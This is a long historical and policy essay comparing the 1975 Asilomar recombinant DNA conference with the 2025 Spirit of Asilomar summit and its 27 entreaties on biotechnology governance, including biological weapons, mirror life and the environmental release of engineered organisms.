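# The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar summit and the legacy of the 1975 recombinant DNA conference

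## What the 1975 conference decided and what it left out

"The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" was a four-day meeting of about 300 people at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast in February 2025. Cobb (2025) reported in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that it produced 27 separately endorsed documents, called entreaties, rather than a single agreed statement. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised the meeting with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia to mark fifty years since molecular biologists met at Asilomar to write safety rules for a new way of altering DNA.

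The 1975 conference is the standard example of scientific self-governance, in which researchers, rather than a legislature or regulator, set and apply the limits on their own work. How far the example supports self-governance depends as much on what happened before and after the conference as on the four days of the meeting.

### The tumour-virus experiment and the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a host cell can copy it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to do this with enzymes. One enzyme cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Pieces with matching ends pair up, and another enzyme seals the join. The researcher then puts the hybrid DNA into a bacterium, typically *E. coli*. The hybrid is often carried on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the bacterium copies along with its own. Each colony that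 grows is a set of identical copies.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use such methods on SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*, and she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in the summer of 1971. The instructor, Robert Pollack, objected at once, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a strain carrying tumour-virus genes could spread from laboratory workers to the public. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the project, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of work. His laboratory had already joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, but nobody put the hybrid into a living cell. When Mertz made more of these hybrids in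 1972, by a much easier method, she sterilised them.

The easier method spread. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used it to copy antibiotic-resistance genes in *E. coli*, and by October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done the same with frog genes. Researchers began calling Berg to ask for materials. Many had in mind "some kind of horror experiment", as Berg put it in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), and had not considered the hazard. Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

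His committee replied with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. They asked only for careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

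The result was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a class of experiments, with no penalty for breaking it. All researchers observed it, though many protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some Europeans suspected a trick, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann on a colleague's fear of an American "closed shop", in which the technique's inventors would keep exploring it while a moratorium kept others out.

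### Matching containment to risk

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants, with 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, plus experts who could help judge the hazards, so nearly all the scientists were molecular biologists. A few lawyers also attended. At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a statement, and on the last day the participants debated it and voted on amended propositions by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with safeguards.

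The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the conference's final text, sets out two principles. Researchers should build containment, the measures that keep engineered organisms from escaping, into the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical (hoods, filters, air locks) or biological. Biological containment meant using a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory and a vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA) that could not move to other hosts. The organisers expected biological containment to be more effective than physical containment, and a weaker bacterium could justify a simpler laboratory.

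| Estimated risk | Main laboratory precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | As above, plus no pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | As above, plus gloves, filtered vacuum lines and negative air pressure | Only those with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
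| High | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

A biologist who wanted to copy frog genes in *E. coli* needed only low-risk containment and the safest host then available. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required stricter containment because it was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Distillations gives the example of putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus, which was at the top of the scale. Berg's abandoned experiment fell in the middle, as the new rules allowed tumour-virus DNA in bacteria if researchers used a weakened host and a moderate-risk laboratory. The participants entirely deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

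The obvious weakness was that nobody knew the risks that containment was supposed to match. James Watson, co-discoverer of the double helix and a signatory of the 1974 letter, said so loudly at the meeting and wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. The organisers agreed that the risks were unknown. They wrote that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and little was known even about how laboratory bacteria fare in the wild. Unlike Watson, they concluded that scientists should start with strict containment, do the missing research, and then revise the rules.

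NIH (1976) announced its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, binding from that day on its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The Federal Register notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The Guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacterial hosts from EK1 to EK3. On average, only one in 100 million cells of an EK2 strain should survive outside the laboratory. The same approach shaped today's four biosafety levels, which biologists use to match laboratory precautions to the hazard of the organism they handle.

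By February 1978, Berg could cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. Yi adds that biologists had discovered introns, stretches that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria cannot edit introns out, so a bacterium was unlikely to make much use of a natural animal gene. The NIH loosened the rules late in 1978 and in January 1980 moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. The histories differ on what happened next. According to Distillations, the Guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that institutions with NIH funding must still comply, and that the NIH has extended the rules in some areas, such as synthetic DNA. Their account is more likely to be right, since the Congressional Research Service (1982) was still describing rules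 that agencies could enforce on anyone who took federal money.

### Why voluntary rules came to bind

Nothing the participants voted for had legal force, and the organisers offered only an outline, attached to their report, of how compliance might be monitored. The field's small size helped. Cernea Clark notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025) that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work, and that they depended on one another for enzymes and plasmids. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale likewise said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that with so few people involved, things could be kept more or less under control.

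The NIH could enforce the Guidelines by withholding support, since it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon adopted the Guidelines for the researchers they funded. Although the rules began as voluntary, an American university biologist in 1977 had to follow them to have a grant.

Participants also feared legal liability and outside control. On the last night, lawyers told them that they could be personally liable for an accident. Alexander Capron, then a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that the group was not competent to weigh the experiments' risks against their benefits, because that was a social decision. The lawyers also warned that if scientists did not take the lead, others who knew less about the research and cared less for it would step in. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled. Cobb thinks this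 is why most participants accepted reform at all. Later events support the lawyers' warning about outside intervention. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists. Scientists lobbied hard against it, Kennedy withdrew his support, and Congress passed none of the bills.

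Private companies did not have to follow the Guidelines, though many did. In early 1977 a University of California team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the resulting bacteria for weeks after discovering the breach, then destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory in those years found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so scientists at Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, had the gene built chemically, which the Guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

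### What the meeting excluded and what it did not know

David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. He argued that human engineering raised questions of values and politics that would confuse the technical discussion. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that scientists and the public had been arguing about human cloning and genetic "improvement" since the 1960s. The conference narrowed that debate to laboratory safety. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but did not.

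Limiting the question was defensible, because the meeting could settle it by a vote in four days, which would not have been possible for the future of human heredity. But the choice of question also determined who counted as an expert. Microbiologists and virologists are the people to ask about whether bacteria escape, though they have no special standing on what the technique should be for.

The meeting dealt with biosafety (protection against accidents) but left aside biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse). The participants seem to have thought the problem of biological weapons was solved, because the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning their development, production and stockpiling, was about to come into force on 26 March 1975. But the treaty had no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and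 members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to Cobb.

Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, on behalf of Cohen, Boyer and their universities. The two inventors had signed the letter calling for a moratorium four months earlier. Berg learned of the application before the meeting and was horrified. Yi reports that he also worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When Robert Helling, a co-author of the early cloning work, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb believes that disclosure would have made the whole effort look like a get-rich-quick scheme. That would have been unfair to Berg, who had misgivings about patenting academic work at all, but the application was still relevant to people voting on how freely the technique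 could be used. Stanford later argued that the patent could improve safety by obliging licensed companies to follow the NIH rules, but Yi finds little evidence that it restrained anyone.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH announced its Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long antagonised the university, asked why such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, helped fill the room. Its Boston chapter had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that the public must have a part in such decisions.

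The council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH's. The resulting ordinance banned P4 work, made the Guidelines compulsory and set up a city biohazards committee. The National Library of Medicine's history mistakenly states that no local proposal became law. Because the ordinance rested on the city's public health powers, it also applied to companies that took no federal money. The hearings are now the subject of a play, and *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026) reports that people see them as a model of public participation.

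University biologists hated the ordinance, and Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it forbade experiments the NIH allowed. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that local regulation helped the biotechnology industry grow around Boston. Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its stricter rules because, as one of its executives wrote, "the battle" had already "been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The Genetics Institute moved to Cambridge in 1982 after residents of Somerville turned it away and it met organised opposition in Boston. Banks and landlords began asking for proof of city approval before they would back a laboratory. By 2024, ninety communities in the region had their own rules.

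Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so their choice of city is weak evidence by itself. In California, Genentech and its rival Cetus looked for towns with less regulation. Biogen's behaviour after it chose Cambridge is stronger evidence that the Cambridge firms wanted rules that would not change once they had built. Biogen discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and worked with officials to revive it and adapt it to manufacturing. The state's biotechnology trade association later promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's.

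### Three memories of 1975

According to Cernea Clark, Campos opened the 2025 summit by saying that people remember the first conference in three competing ways. One is as a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility. Berg was unsure for years whether he would do it again, but he came to a similar view as he got older. Baltimore still thinks things would have gone much worse without the conference.

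In another account, the conference needlessly disrupted science and harmed scientists. Watson was saying this by 1977, when he called the affair "hopelessly overblown". The safety record since then supports his view, though it was not available in 1974.

The last and harshest view is that the conference was an elitist, exclusionary and self-serving attempt to escape oversight. The guest list, the undisclosed patent application and the campaign against the bills in Congress give this view some support. It fits less well with the fact that the NIH rules imposed on university biologists were stricter than the ones they had written for themselves.

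## How the 2025 summit worked and what it produced on biology

The organisers of the 2025 summit chose their guests with the complaints about 1975 in mind. Cernea Clark reports that Campos, in his opening address, called the meeting an "extraordinary and improbable assembly of people" and said that it was partly an attempt to grapple with criticisms of the first one. The summit ran from 23 to 26 February. Rice University, where Campos teaches, organised it with Stanford, where Endy works, and the Science History Institute. It replaced the institute's Gordon Cain Conference, which the institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes as a gathering of historians with a public lecture, a symposium and a book.

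The roughly 300 participants came from 25 countries, according to the Making Science Public blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*. They included social scientists, government officials, artists, members of Indigenous peoples, and campaigners both for and against genetically modified crops. Some came from China and the Global South, which Cobb says had no one at the 1975 meeting. The organisers also recruited a cohort of early-career participants, the Next Generation Leaders. Cernea Clark puts their number at 60. Kosmehl (2025), who was one of them, says 50 in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, but Cobb's estimate that younger researchers made up a fifth of the meeting fits 60 better. Kosmehl works for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, and found the gathering less varied than it looked because most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United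 States.

### Working groups and "recombinations"

The organisers divided the discussion into five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons; AI and biotechnology; synthetic cells, including mirror life; biotechnologies beyond conventional containment; and the framing of biotechnology's future. Each theme had working groups with their own questions, and people could move between them. Margaret Karembu, director of ISAAA AfriCenter, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology in Africa, chaired a group on who shapes the public story of biotechnology. She then joined one on fairness between rich and poor countries, and later looked in on the AI discussion. Some sessions, called "recombinations", mixed people from different themes. Regular plenaries kept everyone informed of the groups' progress.

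This arrangement let the summit cover far more than the 1975 meeting had. But the whole group never argued over one proposal line by line, as the molecular biologists had on their last morning.

Many participants had expected to take firm positions. In *On Trust*, an essay Rice published after the summit, Kong (2025) recalls that people thought they might call for a ban on bioweapons research or agree to forgo work on mirror life. According to Cobb, it soon became clear that the participants could not agree on a position even for each theme. Instead, they left with nearly 30 outline statements and spent about three months revising them online. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, Campos announced on 2 June 2025 that 27 of the statements had gathered enough support.

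### What 10% support means

The organisers published a text if at least 10% of attendees agreed to sign it as authors or endorsers. They called the texts entreaties, meaning "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration", so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

An entreaty needed endorsements from 10% of the 300 attendees, or 30 people, and its own authors counted towards that total. It could therefore be published even if the other 270 disagreed with it or had never read it, and two entreaties that contradicted each other could both pass. The threshold seems to have excluded few texts, since nearly 30 outlines led to 27 published entreaties. Rice University's announcement gives the 10% rule but not the number of endorsements for any text, so readers cannot tell which entreaties barely passed and which had the support of most attendees.

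In 1975, a large majority voted for a single statement that limited experiments they themselves wanted to do. People who signed an entreaty in 2025 were mostly asking somebody else to act, and Making Science Public argues that this left regulators with no promise they could turn into a rule, as the NIH had done with the 1975 statement in 1976.

Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt tried to organize the collection in *Responsible biotechnology*, which *Trends in Biotechnology* published on 1 August 2026. According to Making Science Public, they sorted the 27 entreaties into six groups: regulatory, governance, release, data, research and community. These groups are based on types of problem, whereas most of the summit's own themes were technologies. They looked for ways to reconcile positions that did not obviously agree, without forcing a consensus.

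Cobb divides the texts more simply. Those on a particular threat or invention, such as biological weapons or the release of engineered organisms, are detailed and implicitly aimed at people with power: funders, governments and leading scientists. The broader ones are more aspirational and were written mainly for researchers and activists who already agreed with them.

### Biological weapons and mirror life

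The summit took up biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had kept off their agenda, and participants found them easy to agree on. *Condemning and Making Obsolete Biological Weapons* came from the theme that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman chaired with Andrew Weber. Its signatories oppose developing, stockpiling or using such weapons, all of which international law already forbade. Yousif Shamoo, a Rice biologist who took part, argued that a new condemnation was necessary because states and others had been found to have defied the Biological Weapons Convention. Christine Parthemore, who runs the Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute, told Jon Cohen of *Science* that it mattered for such a group to reaffirm the principle.

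The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virus research, was unimpressed. In *Spineless. Again*, a commentary on Cohen's report, he asks who could possibly defend building bioweapons. The signatories gave up nothing by signing, and the entreaty does not provide the inspections that the treaty lacks. At most, it may strengthen the taboo among biologists, whom any weapons programme would need to recruit.

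Other signatories went a little further, accepting that some experiments should not be done because their risks far outweigh their possible benefits. Their entreaty, which Bossu (2025) quotes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, says scientists should define these experiments by "red lines" and not cross them. Bossu, who writes for a French news site critical of genetic modification, draws attention to the conditional wording. The quoted passage does not specify any red lines.

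There was also broad agreement on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one of them. Immune systems depend on molecules fitting together, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might also be unable to control it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about this in *Science*, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* reports. In their slides in the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), they estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and described the practical benefits as limited. They thought containment might work against accidents but not against someone deliberately undoing it, and concluded that nobody should make these bacteria.

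Cohen reported that nobody at Asilomar argued the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. Cobb describes the resulting position as rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable, which is milder than a ban.

This consensus was less of an achievement than it sounds. Endy and Relman had both co-authored the December warning, and Kosmehl thinks the real discussion took place before the summit. Few researchers were trying to make a mirror bacterium, so hardly anyone at Asilomar had to give up a project. Wain-Hobson adds that the danger was perhaps a decade off, and that the NIH had not already taken a side, whereas it had on altered influenza viruses.

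The same theme produced no consensus on synthetic cells in general. Researchers build these from biological and artificial parts to imitate some of what a living cell does. Kosmehl attended a session run by scientists from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, and came away with an impression of great optimism that synthetic cells would help with everything from public health to climate change. Developers considered the cells safe because something simple and designed by people should behave predictably. Today's synthetic cells are also too fragile to survive in nature, but developers hope eventually to use them outside the laboratory, which would require making them hardier.

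*Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) describes a further difficulty for regulators. The term "synthetic cell" covers everything from chemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to entities with a genome. Existing oversight usually depends on which organism or DNA sequence a researcher is handling, and a synthetic cell may not fit either category. Tucholski, who works at the US National Academies, recommends that regulators consider what the cell can do and where people intend to use it.

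### Organisms meant to be released

The biologists of 1975 wanted engineered bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but bacteria meant to feed a field of maize have to survive outdoors. John Marken, who chaired the theme on biotechnologies beyond conventional containment with Richard Murray, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach equated physical containment with safety. That approach no longer necessarily works for engineered crops, or for microbes intended to clean up pollution or restore an ecosystem. Such releases have already happened. Jonathan Silberg, a Rice biologist in the working groups, pointed to nitrogen-fixing bacteria now on millions of acres of American farmland, and to engineered bacteria that cleaned up a phenol spill in Estonia in 1989.

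One response is to build the containment into the organism, for example with a genetic switch that kills it outside its intended environment. *From domination to partnership*, a paper on microbes for cleaning up pollution, reports that the best laboratory systems let about one cell in 100 billion escape. That rate is a thousand times lower than the survival limit the NIH set for its EK2 bacteria in 1976. But a release of 100 trillion cells would produce about a thousand escapees, and bacteria mutate and swap genes with their neighbours. The paper also reports that in the few large releases to date, the engineered bacteria quickly died back or merged into the local microbial community, with no evidence of ecological disruption. This suggests that escape does not necessarily cause harm, although a few releases are limited evidence.

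Participants in this theme discussed a scale of environmental safety levels, modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Kosmehl writes that on the first day they distinguished managed places such as farms from wild ones. By the last day some wanted to drop "safety" from the name, because they thought the scale should also account for the benefits of a release. Kosmehl saw this as typical of a meeting too eager to promote biotechnology. A biosafety level is useful because it describes only the hazard. There is a reasonable argument for including benefits, since a regulator deciding on a release needs to weigh them, but a grade that combined the two could be the same for a dangerous organism with a very attractive use and a harmless one with no particular use.

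The published entreaty, *Identifying and Addressing the Risk of the Environmental Release of Organisms*, has a more modest aim. It proposes a list of factors for judging any organism's potential hazards, how well they can be measured, and how to reduce them. The list is intended to apply "across the tree of life" and is not claimed to be complete.

This work was useful because there was less to build on than many people might assume. Cobb recalls that during several hours of discussion about how to measure environmental risk, someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told it did not. Cobb also heard a researcher offer to drink a preparation of his own synthetic microbe to prove it was safe, much as a scientist at the 1975 meeting said he had swallowed his. Drinking the microbe without falling ill would not show what it would do in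 a river.

Cernea Clark found that participants spent less time on where regulators should set limits than on how to make the decision process open and inclusive. Some participants left frustrated, but Silberg called the summit "the first leg of a relay race". Cohen listed the use of engineered bacteria on farms among the subjects on which participants reached no consensus.

### Conservation, Indigenous biotechnology and community laboratories

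Two entreaties deal with conservation, where biologists might use genetic engineering to bring back something like the woolly mammoth or the dodo. Cobb says that both set out the arguments on each side and express the hope that people can overcome their differences by working together. Bossu reads them as encouraging the use of bioengineering in conservation, as long as several disciplines are involved. The two readings are partly compatible, because people who agree to work together on a technology usually accept that it has some future. But Cobb is not sure that supporters and opponents can reach any compromise.

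The Next Generation Leaders focused much of their effort on who controls biotechnology. They were especially concerned about bioprospecting, in which companies look for commercially useful genes and compounds in places such as the Amazon, often without much return to the people who live there. A working group on Indigenous biotechnology took up the subject. Kosmehl, who regularly attends negotiations under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, was surprised by its tone. Indigenous representatives typically call for strict regulation at those negotiations. At Asilomar, people described them as owners of "natural capital" with rights over their data, which made them sound like partners in the industry.

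Another entreaty calls for a "democratic and community-centered innovation ecosystem" based on community biology laboratories, where people outside universities and companies can do their own experiments, and on other alternative forms of ownership. Cobb compares this to the self-governing cooperatives that anarchists such as Proudhon proposed in the nineteenth century. He noticed that even its advocates accepted that they would need private money. Karembu's group made more conventional recommendations, including better science communication and involving potential beneficiaries at every stage of development.

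### Topics the summit barely discussed

Cohen's list of subjects without consensus also includes AI and dangerous pathogens. Accounts of the pathogen discussion differ somewhat. Cobb says participants did not discuss gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and especially experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. He also remembers little talk of the origins of COVID-19. Cohen, however, quoted Relman as saying that outsiders often ask what scientists are doing with dangerous pathogens and that "we need to address that question in a serious way". He quoted the Columbia virologist Ian Lipkin as wanting a better definition of "pathogens of concern".

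Both accounts could be right. Cobb spent much of his time in the debates on biological warfare and admits that nobody could follow everything. A few people may well have raised the issue without starting much of a debate. The summit did not settle which experiments on pathogens are too dangerous, although 300 people attended and one theme had "pathogen research" in its title. Cobb suggests that the subject attracted little interest because the meeting concentrated on applications of genetic engineering, and gain-of-function research has no commercial use. Wain-Hobson thinks participants avoided it because it was too controversial.

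Cobb also noted the lack of debate about gene drives, even though critics of the technique attended the summit. Gene drives are genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population and could, for instance, wipe out a region's mosquitoes. He thinks interest has cooled, partly because malaria vaccines now exist.

The third topic Cobb lists as absent is human genetic engineering, including editing embryos and selecting them for desirable traits. Bossu did find an entreaty on human genetic modification, but dismissed it as empty because it only calls for an international debate. The 10% rule may explain the discrepancy, since 30 people could publish a text on a subject that the rest of the summit had hardly discussed.

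Participants chose what to discuss, so unlike in 1975, nobody imposed these omissions. Few of them chose gain-of-function research, although the organisers had specifically drawn attention to it.

Politics may also have had some influence on the summit. The Trump administration was cutting federal research funding as the summit met, and Cobb heard far more about this over meals than in the sessions. According to Cohen, Paul Friedrichs, who had led President Biden's pandemic preparedness office, urged people drafting statements to highlight the promise of the technologies.

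### What has happened since

The summit's discussions reached policymakers before the entreaties were finished. On 27 February 2025, the day after the summit closed, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a workshop on synthetic biology at Stanford with the Hoover Institution. Fifty people discussed much the same five subjects as the summit, to help the OECD prepare recommendations for its members. Jenny Molloy, who had co-chaired the summit's theme on biotechnology's future, brought the main results from Asilomar, according to *The Future of Biotech Governance*, a release from ICGEB, the intergovernmental research centre where she works. No entreaty had yet been through the endorsement process, so she was reporting on the discussions themselves. There is no sign yet that a regulator or funder has turned any of the biology entreaties into a rule.

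Most of the visible follow-up concerns mirror life. The Institut Pasteur held a symposium in Paris in June 2025, where Filippa Lentzos of King's College London spoke of a "window of opportunity" to limit the risk before a mirror bacterium becomes feasible. Meetings followed that autumn in Manchester, covered in Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025), and in Washington, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. Contributors to Think Global Health write that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. The Asilomar summit contributed only a little to this, because the warning in *Science* came first and few people were doing the work anyway.

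The remaining dispute is about research that stops short of a mirror organism. Mirror-image proteins may make good medicines, and according to slides from a later National Academies workshop, this work should continue. But the scientists behind the 2024 warning also oppose funding for the key technologies that would make a mirror bacterium possible, and the same technique can be useful for both medicines and mirror bacteria. In *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Evans and four colleagues, two of whom had signed the warning, call for a "clear, practicable line" that researchers and funders can apply to a given project. They propose a series of points at which to decide whether such research should go further. Governments are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the research institute RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein,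 2026), which explains to officials what mirror life is.

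## What participants and critics concluded about scientists governing themselves

The summit adopted no common position on whether scientists should govern themselves. Abugu (2025), a plant scientist and one of the Next Generation Leaders, wrote in an essay for North Carolina State University that the meeting did not end in consensus. Participants who discussed the question in public mostly agreed that scientists should no longer decide alone. Few said whether other people should be able to refuse a technology or only comment on it.

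### What participants wanted to keep or change

Imperiale, who co-chaired the summit's theme on AI, thinks it was completely appropriate in 1975 to put the experts in a room and let them deal with the dangers. He told NPR that he no longer thinks researchers should be the only people with a say. The tools have become easier and cheaper, many more people can use them, and he believes the stakes are higher.

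Part of the argument is practical. In 1975, when only a handful of laboratories could do the work, an agreement among them controlled most of the risk, and today it would not. But this does not explain why non-scientists deserve a say. Capron, the law professor, gave a reason at that year's conference when he told the biologists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision. If he was right, the experts should not have decided alone even in 1975.

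After describing the three competing memories of the 1975 conference, Campos proposed keeping something more modest from it, "a different kind of spirit of Asilomar", in which people come together face to face, as Cernea Clark reports. Admirers and critics of the first meeting can both accept this, because it leaves open who should make the rules. It also leaves out the vote that concluded the discussions in 1975 and made that meeting effective.

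Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who attended both meetings, missed the focus of the 1975 one. He said, in a passage Wain-Hobson quotes from Cohen's report in *Science*, that the original "was really good, and it was done for all the right reasons". He was disappointed that the second had no clear agenda. Cobb replies, in effect, that a meeting with so many interests and no dominant issue could never have held one focused debate, and that the entreaties are "beginnings, not conclusions". The two men largely agree that the organisers chose breadth, but Roberts thinks they gave up too much focus for it.

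The Next Generation Leaders asked for new institutions. In their opening statement, they called for as much investment in "accessible, equitable, and democratic social structures" as in the technology itself, and warned that the work would take decades. Abugu wants public engagement to include ways for people to dissent, and she cites scholars who recommend a bioethics commission, especially for agricultural biotechnology. She also objects to jargon because it can hide who gets to ask the questions. A commission would give outsiders a permanent place in the discussion, but if it could only advise, researchers and their funders would still make the decisions.

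Cobb's main conclusion was that people should debate whether to develop a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. He argues that technologies are not inevitable, since they depend on funding choices. Mirror life fits his argument well, as no company had a product to lose. Recombinant DNA was already close to commercial use when scientists met to discuss it. Stanford had applied for its patent three months before the 1975 conference, and Boyer co-founded Genentech the year after.

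Scheffler found that biotechnology companies around Boston and their backers welcomed predictable local rules, which complicates Cobb's argument. Investors can evidently accept rules on how to build a laboratory. They have much less reason to accept a ban, so Cobb's advice matters most in decisions about whether to develop something at all. The drawback of acting early, as Watson pointed out in 1975, is that nobody can yet measure the risks.

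### The civil-society statement

On 24 February 2025, the second day of the summit, campaigners publicised an open statement against it. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed so far, including GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food. The signatories agreed that biotechnology needed a broad and open debate, but called the summit a closed event of screened participants "geared towards those who stand to gain".

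They wanted governments to regulate biotechnology under the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. They added that a regulator needs political authority, clear responsibilities and financial independence.

Some evidence suggests that the meeting was closed. GMWatch wrote that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied unsuccessfully to attend, but did not name them. In *Asilomar déjà vu?*, Stevens and Newman (2025) wrote that they knew of one practising scientist whom the organisers had turned away. Journalists had to register, and the organisers encouraged them not to publish until the summit was over. Participants could declare any working discussion off the record. The sponsors included the drug company Amgen, although the organisers said that funders had no influence on the summit's design.

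The guest list is the best evidence against the view that the organisers meant to admit only people who stood to gain. Stevens and Newman, who belong to one of the groups that signed the statement, acknowledge that the organisers invited some civil-society critics. Kosmehl, herself a campaigner, attended on a grant and then published a hostile account.

Kosmehl noticed that participants from the Global South were invited but had no part in organising or structuring the working groups. Inviting people from outside biology was not new. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) is by one of the few non-scientists at the 1975 meeting, who 25 years later brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar, along with social scientists, ethicists and government officials.

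The stronger form of the complaint is about who chooses the participants, since any meeting of 300 people has to be selective. In Cambridge in 1976, an elected council called for a review of the research, the city manager appointed the residents who carried it out, and the council could turn their advice into law. The organisers of the 2025 Asilomar summit selected the participants themselves, and nobody had the power to turn the participants' advice into law.

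Some people working on biosecurity support the signatories' demand for an independent regulator. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes rules for new data that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It criticizes the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, for delegating its many oversight schemes to self-regulatory bodies. It recommends a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders, and rules that cover all scientists, regardless of who funds them. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 met neither condition, since the NIH funded most of the research and private companies were exempt.

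### Whether the problem was trust or risk

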